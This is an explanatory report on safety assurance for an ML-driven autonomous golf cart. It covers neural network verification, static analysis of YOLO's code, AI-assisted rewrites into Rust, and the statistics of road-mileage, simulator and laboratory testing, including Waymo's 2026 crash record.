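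Khlaaf and Ryan recommended that researchers create safety specifications for machine learning that would support actual claims in a safety case, and design networks that are easier to verify. They acknowledged that some vision systems may be intrinsically unverifiable against the properties that matter, in which case a monitor could reduce the need for a proof but not provide one.

### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

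Proof methods have improved a great deal since the topic note. In 2017, Reluplex needed about 110 hours of computing to prove one ACAS Xu property for 41 networks, and it timed out on four others. In the 2025 competition, three tools each settled all 186 combinations of property and network within 116 seconds per combination, although they also had newer hardware. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* now shows engineers how to run the check in commercial software.

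Size is also less of an obstacle than it was. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of the properties allowed only one pixel to change. In the main track of the 2026 competition, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. Verification tools still do poorly on transformers, the type of network behind today's large AI models. In 2025, the best tool settled only 125 of 200 problems on two transformers that researchers had made small.

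A safety case that cites a verifier's answer also needs a side claim that the verifier is right. In 2026, the organisers recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Rounding is part of the problem, as it was for Reluplex, because an input may violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

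One network in the competition is a much smaller version of YOLO, the cart's object detector, and takes pictures only 52 pixels square. The property to be proved is that, for any disturbance of the picture within a set limit, at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this in 61 of 72 cases in 2025. This is an advance on the methods that Khlaaf and Ryan reviewed, but the property covers only robustness around pictures that somebody has already chosen. The proof shows that an existing detection survives the disturbance, so it would not reveal that YOLO had missed a pedestrian in the original picture.

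### Attempts to specify what a camera sees

Some researchers have tried to give η a physical meaning. In one set of 100 problems, the permitted disturbance is a movement of the camera in a room, which a robotics engineer can relate to real vibration. Three tools proved at least 94 of the 100 properties in 2025, but the problems allow only tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

A more ambitious approach uses a second network to generate the pictures. Researchers at Stony Brook University trained one to draw the view from a vehicle when another vehicle is a chosen distance ahead. They joined it to a network that estimates the distance from the picture. The combined network takes the true distance as input and outputs an estimate, so a tool can check whether the two are close. In 2025, the leading tools proved this property in 9 of the 21 problems and refuted it in the other 12.

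A similar set of problems concerns an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. The generator produces the camera's view for any given position and heading, and the tools check that the steering command stays close to that of a simple linear model. The tools proved 59 of 60 such properties. The problems came out of work on closed-loop verification, which checks a network together with the vehicle it controls. Closed-loop verification has an advantage for safety because "the aircraft stays near the centre line" is easier to write down than a definition of what the camera should recognise. For ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues had proved properties of the advice but left it to future work to show that aircraft following it would avoid collisions.

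In CAE terms, these generators introduce a substitution. The proof concerns generated pictures, so engineers need a side claim that the generator can produce every kind of view that matters in reality. The vehicle generator represents the whole environment with four numbers, and the taxiway generator with two. If a generator never draws a pedestrian in a hospital gown, a proof about its pictures does not cover that pedestrian. Showing that it covers all real pedestrians would require the description of pedestrians that was missing to begin with. The approach is probably most promising in narrow settings such as taxiways, where the range of views is small and engineers can compare the generator with a large sample of real ones.

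The competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, lets engineers state relations between several networks, or between several runs of the same one, which the old version could not express. Engineers still have to state these relations in terms of the networks' numerical inputs and outputs.

### Cheaper proofs

AI is greatly reducing the effort needed for the proving itself. Two researchers at Stony Brook used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, with 2,278.6 points to the winner's 2,344.0, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it in the main track. AI systems also write mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step.

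Such a proof starts from a precise statement of what it has to show. There is no equivalent statement for the cart. An AI system could draft a definition of a pedestrian, perhaps a very detailed one, but this would be a concretion step, and somebody would have to justify the side claim that the definition includes everyone the cart must not hit. A proof checker can confirm that a network satisfies the definition, but it cannot check whether the definition covers a child bending down to tie a shoelace.

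## Static analysis of the software around the network

A trained network is a file of numbers. Ordinary software trains the network, loads it, feeds it pictures and passes its results to the rest of the vehicle. Programmers wrote this software, and some of its requirements can be stated without defining a pedestrian. For example, it should never read past the end of an array.

Static analysis checks such properties by examining a program's code without running it. Suppose one line divides a total by a count. The analyser traces every route by which the count can get its value, and reports a possible division by zero if any route leaves the count at zero, even if no test ever took that route. Some reports are false alarms, because the tool cannot always detect that a route is impossible.

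### Why ordinary bugs are harder to judge in a learning system

In a conventional program, an engineer can usually see what an array is for and work out what happens if the code reads beyond it. In the fourth TIGARS topic note, part of the collection by Bloomfield and colleagues, Khlaaf and Ryan explain that the effect of such a read is much harder to predict in a network. One stray value used in its many multiplications may change the label or make no difference, depending on how sensitive the network is to that value.

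A bug in the training code may be harder to notice than a crash, because the weights can still be of ordinary size and the network can still label most pictures sensibly. The developers could easily blame the remaining mistakes on too little training data.

Invalid numbers can also spread. Khlaaf and Ryan cite a robotics system in which a NaN ("not a number", the result of a calculation such as zero divided by zero) could cause uncontrolled acceleration. Any test of whether a NaN is greater than a number is false, so a rule such as "if the speed is above the limit, slow down" would not take effect. If NaNs got into a detector's weights, its scores could also become NaNs. Software that reports an object only when its score is above 0.5 would then report that the road is empty.

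### What the analysis of YOLO found

An early version of the golf cart's speed control used YOLO. Khlaaf and Ryan ran Polyspace Bug Finder, a commercial analyser, on YOLO's C and C++ source code. They covered the main classification program and the libraries for training, image handling and matrix arithmetic. They also included third-party code for graphics processors and webcams to look for problems between tasks running at the same time.

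The tool reported several kinds of possible error:

- **Memory leaks.** The code opened files without closing them and set aside memory without releasing it, which could eventually cause crashes or corrupted data.
- **Unchecked calls to free().** A C program uses this function to give back a block of memory. In a large number of places, the code did not check that the call was valid.
- **Divisions by zero.** Some were in the training code, including the calculation of the network's cost, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.
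- **Conflicting access to an image buffer.** One task could change a stored picture while another was using it.

Khlaaf and Ryan expected the divisions by zero to cause crashes if the cart trained its network while in use. However, the 2019 article lists some of them as floating-point divisions, which normally produce an infinity or a NaN and let the program continue. The effect then depends on whether the code only prints the result or uses it to adjust the weights.

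They also found that the code broke two mandatory rules of MISRA C:2012, guidelines for using C in critical systems that originated in the car industry. According to MathWorks' *MISRA C:2012 Rule 21.17*, functions that handle text must not read or write beyond the memory their arguments refer to. Copying "Too long to fit" into a space sized for "Short" breaks this rule. Khlaaf and Ryan thought that a corrupted configuration file might exploit the weakness and crash YOLO or prevent it from starting.

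The other rule requires a program to give such functions a suitable size. MathWorks' *MISRA C:2012 Rule 21.18* lists comparing six bytes when one of the two blocks has only five as a violation. The rule is about access beyond the end of a block, which can change a neighbouring value immediately. Khlaaf and Ryan describe the likely result as a memory leak, but that is a different fault, in which a program gradually uses up memory.

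#### From a call to free() to a missed pedestrian

Khlaaf and Ryan warn that the unchecked calls could lead YOLO to load "incorrect (but potentially plausible) weights". They do not explain how. The 2019 article refers to the validity of the data that free() returns, but free() returns no data. One plausible path is this:

1. The program gives back a block of memory that holds some of the network's weights, but continues to use it.
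2. Another part of the program receives the same block and stores part of an image there, as numbers between 0 and 1.
3. The network reads those numbers as weights. They are of ordinary size, so nothing crashes.
4. A pedestrian who should score 0.8 scores 0.3, and YOLO does not report them.
5. The control software maintains its speed, leaving the LiDAR as the only thing that might stop the cart.

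Khlaaf and Ryan suggest that the vehicle should check whether YOLO has crashed and enter a safe state if it has. That would not help here, because YOLO runs normally throughout.

#### From a shared buffer to a damaged picture

The buffer conflict was in a demonstration that displayed a live webcam stream while YOLO processed it. Khlaaf and Ryan assumed for the exercise that a vehicle might use similar code to show a driver what the network had detected. If only the display were damaged, the driver might lose confidence and take over, but a driverless taxi has no driver to take over.

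The fault would be more serious if YOLO itself read the damaged picture. The upper half might come from one moment and the lower half from the next, so that a pedestrian's head and legs no longer lined up. YOLO could then miss the person or detect something that was not there. At 30 pictures a second and 15 km/h, the cart moves only about 14 centimetres between pictures, so one bad picture would probably do no harm. If the fault recurred for a second, the cart would travel more than four metres on bad data. Khlaaf and Ryan also thought the danger might depend on repeated failures, and that the decision-making software would need a way to handle them.

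### What the YOLO study left open

Khlaaf and Ryan did not measure whether any of these bugs changed the network's labels. They give no counts, and they describe many of the errors as potential, so some may be false alarms. They planned to review the code next to identify which important functions the bugs affected. To test directly whether a bug in the training code changes labels, one could fix it, retrain the network from the same starting point with the same data, and compare the two networks on the same pictures.

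The study shows that an established tool, Polyspace Bug Finder, can analyse the software around a network and give engineers specific problems to fix. But a clean result would have been fairly weak evidence that the software was free of errors. MathWorks' *Differences Between Polyspace Bug Finder and Polyspace Code Prover* warns that bug finding is not sufficient for critical components, because errors can remain after engineers have fixed every defect the tool reports. The company's other tool, Code Prover, checks every relevant operation for certain kinds of error. It marks an operation green if it can prove that the error cannot occur, red if the error is certain, and orange if it cannot decide.

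A safety case could use a fully green result to support the claim "this code never divides by zero". The case would also need a side claim that the code runs under the conditions the engineers gave the tool.

### Was there no static analysis for Python?

YOLO's code is in C and C++, but developers build and train many networks in Python. In the 2019 article, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that "no static analysis techniques or tools exist" for Python code. The topic note made the narrower claim that nothing existed "beyond simple linter analyses" (linters check code for common mistakes and poor style). Both statements were wrong when they appeared, although they reflected a real problem.

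Python is dynamically typed, which means the same name can refer to a number at one moment and a piece of text at the next. An analyser therefore often cannot determine which operations are valid. For example, a function might return the distance to the nearest vehicle ahead, or None, Python's empty value, if there isn't one. Code that checks whether the distance is below three metres will work when there is a vehicle ahead but fail when the road is empty.

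Type checkers find this kind of mistake without running the program, if the programmer has declared what the function may return. One type checker, mypy, was in wide use before 2019, and the topic note lists it in its references. A separate tool like this can check such declarations before a program runs, even though Python does not enforce them at run time, as Khlaaf and Ryan object.

In 2018, Marco Eilers and Peter Müller of ETH Zurich presented Nagini, a tool that can prove that Python code meets conditions its programmers have written down. It requires type declarations and supports only part of the language. Khlaaf and Ryan argue more convincingly that machine-learning developers are unlikely to restrict themselves to such a subset.

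Researchers in France have since developed Mopsa, which analyses Python without handwritten conditions and looks for errors that would stop the program. A later extension follows calls from Python into C. This matters for machine learning because its Python libraries do most of their arithmetic in compiled code. The researchers tried the extension on small libraries, far simpler than a framework such as PyTorch.

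OpenText's security scanner handles recent Python, according to OpenText's *Static Application Security Testing 26.1* (2026), but such scanners look for known kinds of weakness and don't prove that code is free of them. MathWorks' *Polyspace Code Prover* describes exhaustive checking for C, C++ and Ada. The gap in tools for Python is therefore narrower than Adelard's researchers claimed. Engineers have many ways to find bugs in Python, but apparently still have no established way to check a whole machine-learning framework as thoroughly as Code Prover checks C.

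#### Overflow in Python

Both publications also state that Python's design rules out overflow and underflow, which occur when a number is too large or too small for the computer to store. This is true of Python's built-in whole numbers, which take up as much memory as they need, but not of its floating-point numbers. Multiplying 10⁻²⁰⁰ by itself in Python gives exactly zero, and Khlaaf and Ryan were concerned that underflow could put a zero where a network needs a small number.

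NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, also stores whole numbers in a fixed number of bits. Images usually use eight bits for each brightness value, which allows values from 0 to 255. If a program adds 100 to an array of such pixels, a pixel with a brightness of 200 changes to 44, because values start again from zero after 255. The light grey pixel becomes dark, and NumPy gives no error message. Developers often brighten training pictures to add variety, so this mistake could result in a network being trained on damaged images.

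A type checker would not normally detect this error, because the result is still a valid array of brightness values. It also would not detect that a programmer had swapped the width and height of the box around a pedestrian, since both are numbers.

### Rewriting the code in another language

The topic note advises organisations to consider rewriting deployed safety-critical software in a verifiable language if suitable tools for Python are unavailable. Khlaaf and Ryan also mention researchers who built a machine-learning system inside a proof assistant, a program for writing computer-checked proofs, so they could prove the implementation free of errors.

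AI agents have made cost a much weaker objection to a rewrite than it was in 2020. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the Zig language to Rust. Agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used.

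*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a similar project that produced 800,000 lines of Rust. The project took about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that it took around $120,000 in AI use and three weeks of Toub's time. The closest match to the TIGARS advice is in *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026), which describes a Microsoft product that started in Python. Its developers moved it to Rust while customers were using it, and agents wrote most of the code.

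None of these systems is safety-critical. Bun is a tool for programmers, and the other two run AI assistants.

Rust is a memory-safe language, which means its compiler and built-in checks prevent a program from misusing memory, except in sections marked "unsafe". It would deal with most, but not all, of the kinds of error that Khlaaf and Ryan found in YOLO.

| Error in the C code | What happens in safe Rust |
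|---|---|
| Using memory after giving it back | The compiler rejects the program |
| Changing a picture while another task reads it | The compiler rejects the program unless the tasks take turns |
| Reading or writing past the end of a block | The program stops instead of touching neighbouring memory |
| Memory leak | Automatic clean-up prevents most leaks |
| Floating-point division by zero | The program continues with an infinity or a NaN |

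Stopping the program helps the cart only if something else detects this and applies the brakes. The check that YOLO is still running could not detect weights that were wrong but plausible, but it would be useful here.

Memory safety also doesn't prove that a program is correct. A Rust program that brakes when the gap is above three metres, instead of below, compiles without errors. A rewrite may not remove all the unsafe code either. About 4% of Bun's Rust is in unsafe sections, largely because it calls C and C++ libraries, and a rewritten YOLO would probably still call the chip maker's code for graphics processors. Reviewing agents found a use of freed memory in translated code that had compiled cleanly.

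In CAE terms, a rewrite is a substitution, with a side claim that the new program behaves like the old one wherever the safety case depends on it. Sumner's evidence for this was a language-independent test suite with more than a million checks. The rewrite passed them all but still introduced 19 known regressions. In one, a line that looked almost the same in both languages ran in the Rust program's debug build but was missing from the release build that users run. Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing program serves as a specification, but adds that agents miss its hidden behaviour.

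A close translation can also preserve old faults. Bun's translation carried over an error in counting positions in a list, and a faithful translation of YOLO would miss the same pedestrians as the original. Its scores might also differ slightly, since adding the same floating-point numbers in a different order can change the result. Engineers would therefore have to repeat the recognition tests on the new version before relying on the old results.

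## Road mileage, laboratory tests and simulation as evidence

Neither proof nor code analysis could show that the golf cart's software would detect a pedestrian, so the evidence for that claim has to come mainly from watching the system work. Engineers can do this on public roads, on a test track, in a laboratory or in a simulator. Public roads are the most realistic setting, but the number of miles needed limits what they can show about rare accidents.

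### How many miles are enough

Suppose that cars of one type are involved in deaths at a rate of λ (the Greek letter lambda) per mile. If every mile carries the same small risk, and events on one mile do not affect the next, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−λn). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the clean record must be so long that a car with rate λ would achieve it only 5% of the time:

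e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, and n ≈ 3.0/λ

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is below the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

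Injuries are far more common than deaths, so testing a claim about the injury rate takes much less driving. At the reported American rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives about 3.9 million miles. Kalra and Paddock accepted that test driving could settle claims about injuries if the cars performed perfectly. Their conclusion that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" rests mainly on the driving needed to test claims about deaths, and on the aim of demonstrating safety before the cars go on sale.

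Philippa Ryan and Gareth Fletcher of Adelard and Kazuki Imai of Witz quote this conclusion in the TIGARS topic note on simulation and testing, part of the collection by Bloomfield and colleagues. However, they introduce it with a human fatality rate of "2 - 3 per billion miles", about a quarter of RAND's 10.9 per billion. At 2.5 per billion, the formula gives 1.2 billion miles, not RAND's 275 million. Ryan, Fletcher and Imai do not explain the lower rate, which may come from a country with safer roads or count only people inside cars. The mismatch does not weaken their argument, because a safer human driver is harder to match.

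The argument is older than self-driving cars. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, complains that the RAND report mentions neither of two earlier papers about aircraft, by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini. Lorenzo Strigini works at City's Centre for Software Reliability, so Adelard's academic partner knew the problem well. Under aviation rules, the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour. By the same formula, showing this from operation alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft.

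The formula also applies to the imaginary estate and city from the earlier golf cart example. The estate's owners accept one injury per 60,000 kilometres, so they need 180,000 kilometres without an injury, which would take their single cart 30 years. The city's target is 300 times stricter, but its 500 carts would cover the necessary 55 million kilometres in three years. A large fleet can therefore produce the evidence quickly, but doing so exposes the public to the risk being measured.

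### Adding what engineers knew before the test

The calculation above assumes the testers knew nothing about the car before road testing began. In practice, they would not let it onto a public road without some reason to think it safe. Bayesian inference can take such reasons into account. It starts with a "prior", a set of probabilities for the possible accident rates, and updates them as evidence arrives.

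A full prior needs a probability for every possible rate, and no engineer can justify one in that much detail. Analysts often choose a mathematically convenient curve instead. The choice hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but a test with no deaths provides so little that the arbitrary parts of the curve can determine the answer.

To get round this, researchers at Heriot-Watt University and City adapted a method called conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), and extended it in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). The assessor states only a probability θ (theta) that the fatality rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε (epsilon), and a floor below which no car's rate could fall, since even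 a car with perfect software can burst a tyre. Many prior distributions fit these two statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the claim.

For a test of n miles without a death, and a claim that the rate is at most p, where p is higher than the goal, the theorem gives:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The formula compares two hypothetical cars, one that barely meets the goal and one that is barely worse than the claim allows. This small shortfall makes the second car as hard as possible to detect by driving.

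Zhao and colleagues take RAND's figure for the human fatality rate and set a goal 100 times lower. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure before testing that the car meets the goal, which is odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test must multiply the odds by about 2.1. A car at the goal rate has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a fatality, while a car at the human rate has a 47% chance. The ratio of these chances is about 2.1, so 69 million miles without a fatality would be enough.

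| Confidence before the test that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

The figure in the middle row comes from applying the formula to a 50% chance, and it is almost the same as RAND's 275 million miles. An assessor with less than 50% confidence needs more driving than RAND's method requires.

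The reduction in the last row depends on being 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers before it has driven anywhere. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simulation, or from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning that engineers can verify in the usual way. For the golf cart, nobody had evidence to justify a figure like 90%. The method is still useful there because it shows how much of the final confidence would come from an assumption. The method cannot support any claim stricter than the goal, however far the car drives.

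With the same 90% prior and a floor of one death per 10¹⁵ miles, the theorem implies that one death during the test would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Under what is now the worst-case prior, a good car would almost never have a fatal accident, so a single one is strong evidence that the car is not good.

#### When the software changes

Both calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Zhao and colleagues provide a second theorem for a car that gets new software or moves to a new city. To use it, the assessor must state a probability φ that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

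Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, all of those miles count for the new version, which needs no further testing. With 99% confidence, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed.

This odd result arises because the 90% prior was about the old version, but the assessor has only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse. In CAE terms, φ is the assessor's confidence in the side claim that lets the old version's record count as evidence for the new one, and small doubts about that claim greatly weaken the argument.

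### Building confidence from early operation

A company deciding whether to run a few vehicles for another year may need to know only how likely they are to get through that year without an accident, rather than their lifetime accident rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how a record of safe operation can justify a further, limited period of operation. They first set out the approach in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021).

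The simplest version starts with a probability P that the self-driving function has no fault that could cause a mishap. Suppose the vehicles have already operated without a mishap, and the company wants to run them for k times as long again. Let a be the chance that a faulty design would have survived the past operation. Its chance of surviving both periods is then a^(k+1), and Bayes' theorem gives:

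confidence in the next period = [P + (1 − P)a^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)a]

The value of a is unknown, so the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence. For P = 0.9 and k = 5, that value is about 0.69, which gives a confidence of 94%. The worst case lies between the extremes because a much more dangerous design would probably have failed already, and a much safer one would probably survive the next period too.

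Increasing P to 0.92 raises confidence to 95%. A mine with a fixed number of driverless lorries could then use one year without a mishap to justify operating for another five. If P were only 0.5, the mine could justify about ten more weeks.

A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time. When k is 5, the total can grow to six times its present value before the allowance runs out, and the fleet reaches that point at √6, or about 2.45, times its present age. One safe year therefore justifies only another 1.45 years. Bishop and colleagues also consider a fleet whose production rate quadruples after five years. The period for which the company can be confident immediately drops from 7.2 years to 4.5. The company could use this calculation to decide how quickly to expand.

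The method assumes that each trip or mile carries the same independent risk, and that the vehicle's design and use do not change. It also requires a record with no mishaps, because a single mishap caused by the self-driving function proves that it has a dangerous fault. These conditions suit a vehicle in a mine or factory much better than a car on public roads.

For a car that can drive anywhere, Bishop and colleagues do not expect much initial confidence that it has no dangerous fault. They offer an approximation for the first months of testing. If the assessor is 80% confident that the car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence in each new stage, then k is 3, so one test car that completes a month safely would justify running three the next month. They consider this acceptable for about the first 100 vehicle-months.

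The golf cart falls between these cases because it was meant for private property but would meet pedestrians there. The approach would suit a trial on an estate, provided the developers had evidence for P and stopped changing the software during the trial.

### The driverless record in 2026

By the end of June 2026, the American robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, close to RAND's figure of 275 million, which once seemed out of reach. RAND separated claims about injuries from claims about deaths, and the two have fared very differently.

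The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. That difference is far too large to be due to chance.

These figures come from the company that runs the cars, but it bases them on legally required crash reports and publishes the data so others can repeat the analysis. Peer-reviewed studies using earlier data support them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of these, by Kusano and colleagues. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. The second, from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found that crashes between vehicles at junctions had fallen most.

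The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent American research body, published its own comparison in July 2026. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that, over about 50 million miles, the cars had a 68% lower rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

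The mileage supports much weaker conclusions about deaths. At RAND's rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would fall just short of 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than RAND's, and with one death it would fall well short. The comparison is also rough, because RAND used a national average for all roads, while Waymo's figures exclude motorways. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, so it publishes no separate rate for them and counts them together with serious injuries.

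Kalra and Paddock's conclusion therefore still holds for demonstrating safety before release. Waymo collected most of its evidence by running a taxi service after it had decided, on other grounds, that the cars were safe enough. It describes the mileage as a check after the event and relies on a safety case to approve each release. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the reliability of machine-learning components, confirms that researchers still regard mileage alone as impractical for the rarest and worst accidents.

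The results also apply only to conditions like those in the record. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. The data include almost no driving in snow. A different company's car, or the same car in a snowy city, would need a new argument.

#### One record for many versions

Waymo's total combines miles driven by many versions of its software and hardware. The company explains that dividing the miles between versions would leave too few for each comparison. Combining them is reasonable for judging whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but the total is weaker evidence about the version that will carry passengers tomorrow.

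The second theorem from Zhao and colleagues gives some idea of how much driving an update would require. According to Quartz, Waymo's cars had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026. The fleet was therefore adding roughly 50 million miles a quarter, or four million a week. If Waymo were 99% sure that an update did no harm, the 19 million miles in the theorem's example would take about five weeks. At 80%, the 170 million would take about ten months. If important updates came more often than that, no version would build up enough miles of its own.

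The problem is smaller for injury crashes. Human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes over four million miles in these cities, so a badly faulty update should show up within weeks. A fault that caused one extra death in 100 million miles would not show up that quickly.

Waymo uses simulation for evidence about deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Such tests can quickly cover what would take centuries on the road, but a safety case that uses them needs a side claim that the simulator behaves like the real world. The golf cart experiments show how this claim can fail.

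### The golf cart in a simulator

Ryan, Fletcher and Imai distinguish four settings for testing. In a fully virtual test, the software receives computer-generated data. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, it runs on the real equipment but in artificial surroundings. The other two are trials on a closed track and on public roads. As the setting becomes more realistic, engineers have less control over the conditions, and it becomes harder to repeat a test or find out why it failed.

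The team tested the cart in the first two settings early in its development. They derived ordinary scenarios from the design specification and took scenarios covering failures, performance limits and misuse from an earlier safety analysis. They wanted to learn whether existing test methods worked for a system with a learned component, and how much the simulated surroundings differed from real ones.

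The virtual tests used the ViViD ("Virtualized Verification into automatic Driving") simulator. It simulated the cart on an ordinary road, where testers could add vehicles and pedestrians or introduce faults into the sensor data. The most serious problems concerned timing.

The simulated LiDAR was too slow to match the real system's timing, so the team used only the data from 15 degrees either side of straight ahead. They argued that this did not affect the scenarios they were running. But three metres ahead, this field of view reaches only 80 centimetres to each side, so it would miss a person stepping off the kerb two metres to one side. The tests can therefore support claims about objects ahead of the cart, but not about whether the LiDAR would detect that person.

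Even on a very powerful computer, the team's simulation could process only about 57 seconds of data in a minute, and the delay accumulated. After one minute, the software could be working on information three seconds old, and a cart at 15 km/h travels 12.5 metres in that time. If the cart stopped too late in a test, the engineers could not tell whether the braking rule was wrong or the data was out of date. The cart also compares its camera data with its LiDAR data, so both need to describe the same moment. The team tried to synchronise them by waiting for the slower one, but this did not fully solve the problem.

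The time each processing cycle took varied between simulation runs, so the same scenario could produce different results. This undermines regression testing, in which engineers repeat old tests after a change to check that nothing has got worse. Suppose the cart stops two metres from a pedestrian before a software update and 1.6 metres away afterwards. If the unchanged software already varies by half a metre between runs, the update may have made no difference. Engineers could run each version many times and compare the averages, but they might still miss a rare failure. Ryan, Fletcher and Imai concluded that only a simulator with strict real-time execution would have solved the problem, and that this was impractical with off-the-shelf software.

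### The golf cart in the laboratory

For the hardware tests, the team put the real cart on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a vehicle drive while staying in place. They placed panels with pictures of a person or a car in front of the cart. With nothing ahead, it accelerated to its planned top speed and held it, which showed that the basic driving behaviour worked.

The room was much smaller than a road, so the team reduced the cart's speeds and distance limits in proportion. The cart's vision sensors had been fairly accurate at the original distances but gave widely varying readings at the shorter ones. Scaling down also affected the response timing.

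Scaling down a test also distorts braking, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. A vehicle at a quarter of its normal speed needs only about a sixteenth of the distance to brake. If the testers reduce the available distance to a quarter, the vehicle has four times as much room, relative to its braking distance, as it would at normal speed, so passing the test is weak evidence that it can stop in time on a road.

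#### The car that became a bed

YOLO recognised the printed car so rarely that the experiments with a vehicle ahead were almost impossible. The picture had a lot of white space around it, and YOLO often labelled the whole panel a "bed". It also identified some laboratory equipment as a "fridge".

Ryan, Fletcher and Imai thought YOLO probably labelled the car "bed" because it had learned from pictures with different surroundings. They suggested printing the car on a road background. They also noted that YOLO often gave "car" as a second, less confident answer, so the software could ignore "bed" and use the next label.

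The first suggestion would improve the test, while the second would change the system to suit the test. Removing "bed" might be harmless on a private estate, but it would not show that YOLO recognises real cars, and the next odd panel might produce a different wrong label. Nor does the result show that the cart would miss a real car, because real cars have no white border. A test with flat panels needs a side claim that YOLO responds to them as it does to real objects. This result refutes that claim for the panel used, so even a correct label would have been poor evidence.

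#### One signal, one full stop

After a single safety brake signal, the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely, which its documentation did not mention. This mattered because the distance readings were inconsistent from one picture to the next, and the software sometimes signalled the cart to brake for a stationary object at a safe distance.

At 30 pictures a second, a system that makes this mistake once in 10,000 pictures would stop about every five and a half minutes. The stops might only annoy passengers, but a vehicle behind could run into the cart. The test refutes a claim that the cart tolerates isolated sensor errors. Ryan, Fletcher and Imai treat the problem as a fault in the resilience specification, since the design allowed one bad reading to stop the vehicle.

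They proposed that the cart should brake only after several consecutive brake signals. That would remove isolated errors but slow the response to real hazards. Waiting for five pictures would add about 70 centimetres to the stopping distance at 15 km/h. The change would help less if the errors come in runs, as they may when successive pictures show nearly the same scene.

#### The obstacle in the blind spot

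The LiDAR was meant to cover the camera's blind spot, but in one test it either failed to detect an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly. The testers then moved the obstacle to a place where the LiDAR could detect it and send the brake signal. According to the LiDAR's log, however, the cart should have stopped much earlier than it did, and the testers had not found the reason when they wrote about the test.

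This is the most worrying of the three results for the safety case. If the LiDAR misses an object that the camera cannot see, nothing else on the cart can detect it. Moving the obstacle let the team test the rest of the braking process, but the successful stop is evidence only for the new position. The safety case would need a map of where the LiDAR can detect objects, and another safeguard for any gaps.

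#### Why the simulator missed all three

None of these three problems appeared in ViViD, where the simulated tests concentrated on the control algorithm. The problems came from how the bought-in equipment behaved, and from the difference between the surroundings the designers had assumed and those the equipment could handle. A simulator contains only the behaviour its builders put into it, and they could not have included an undocumented braking rule because they did not know about it.

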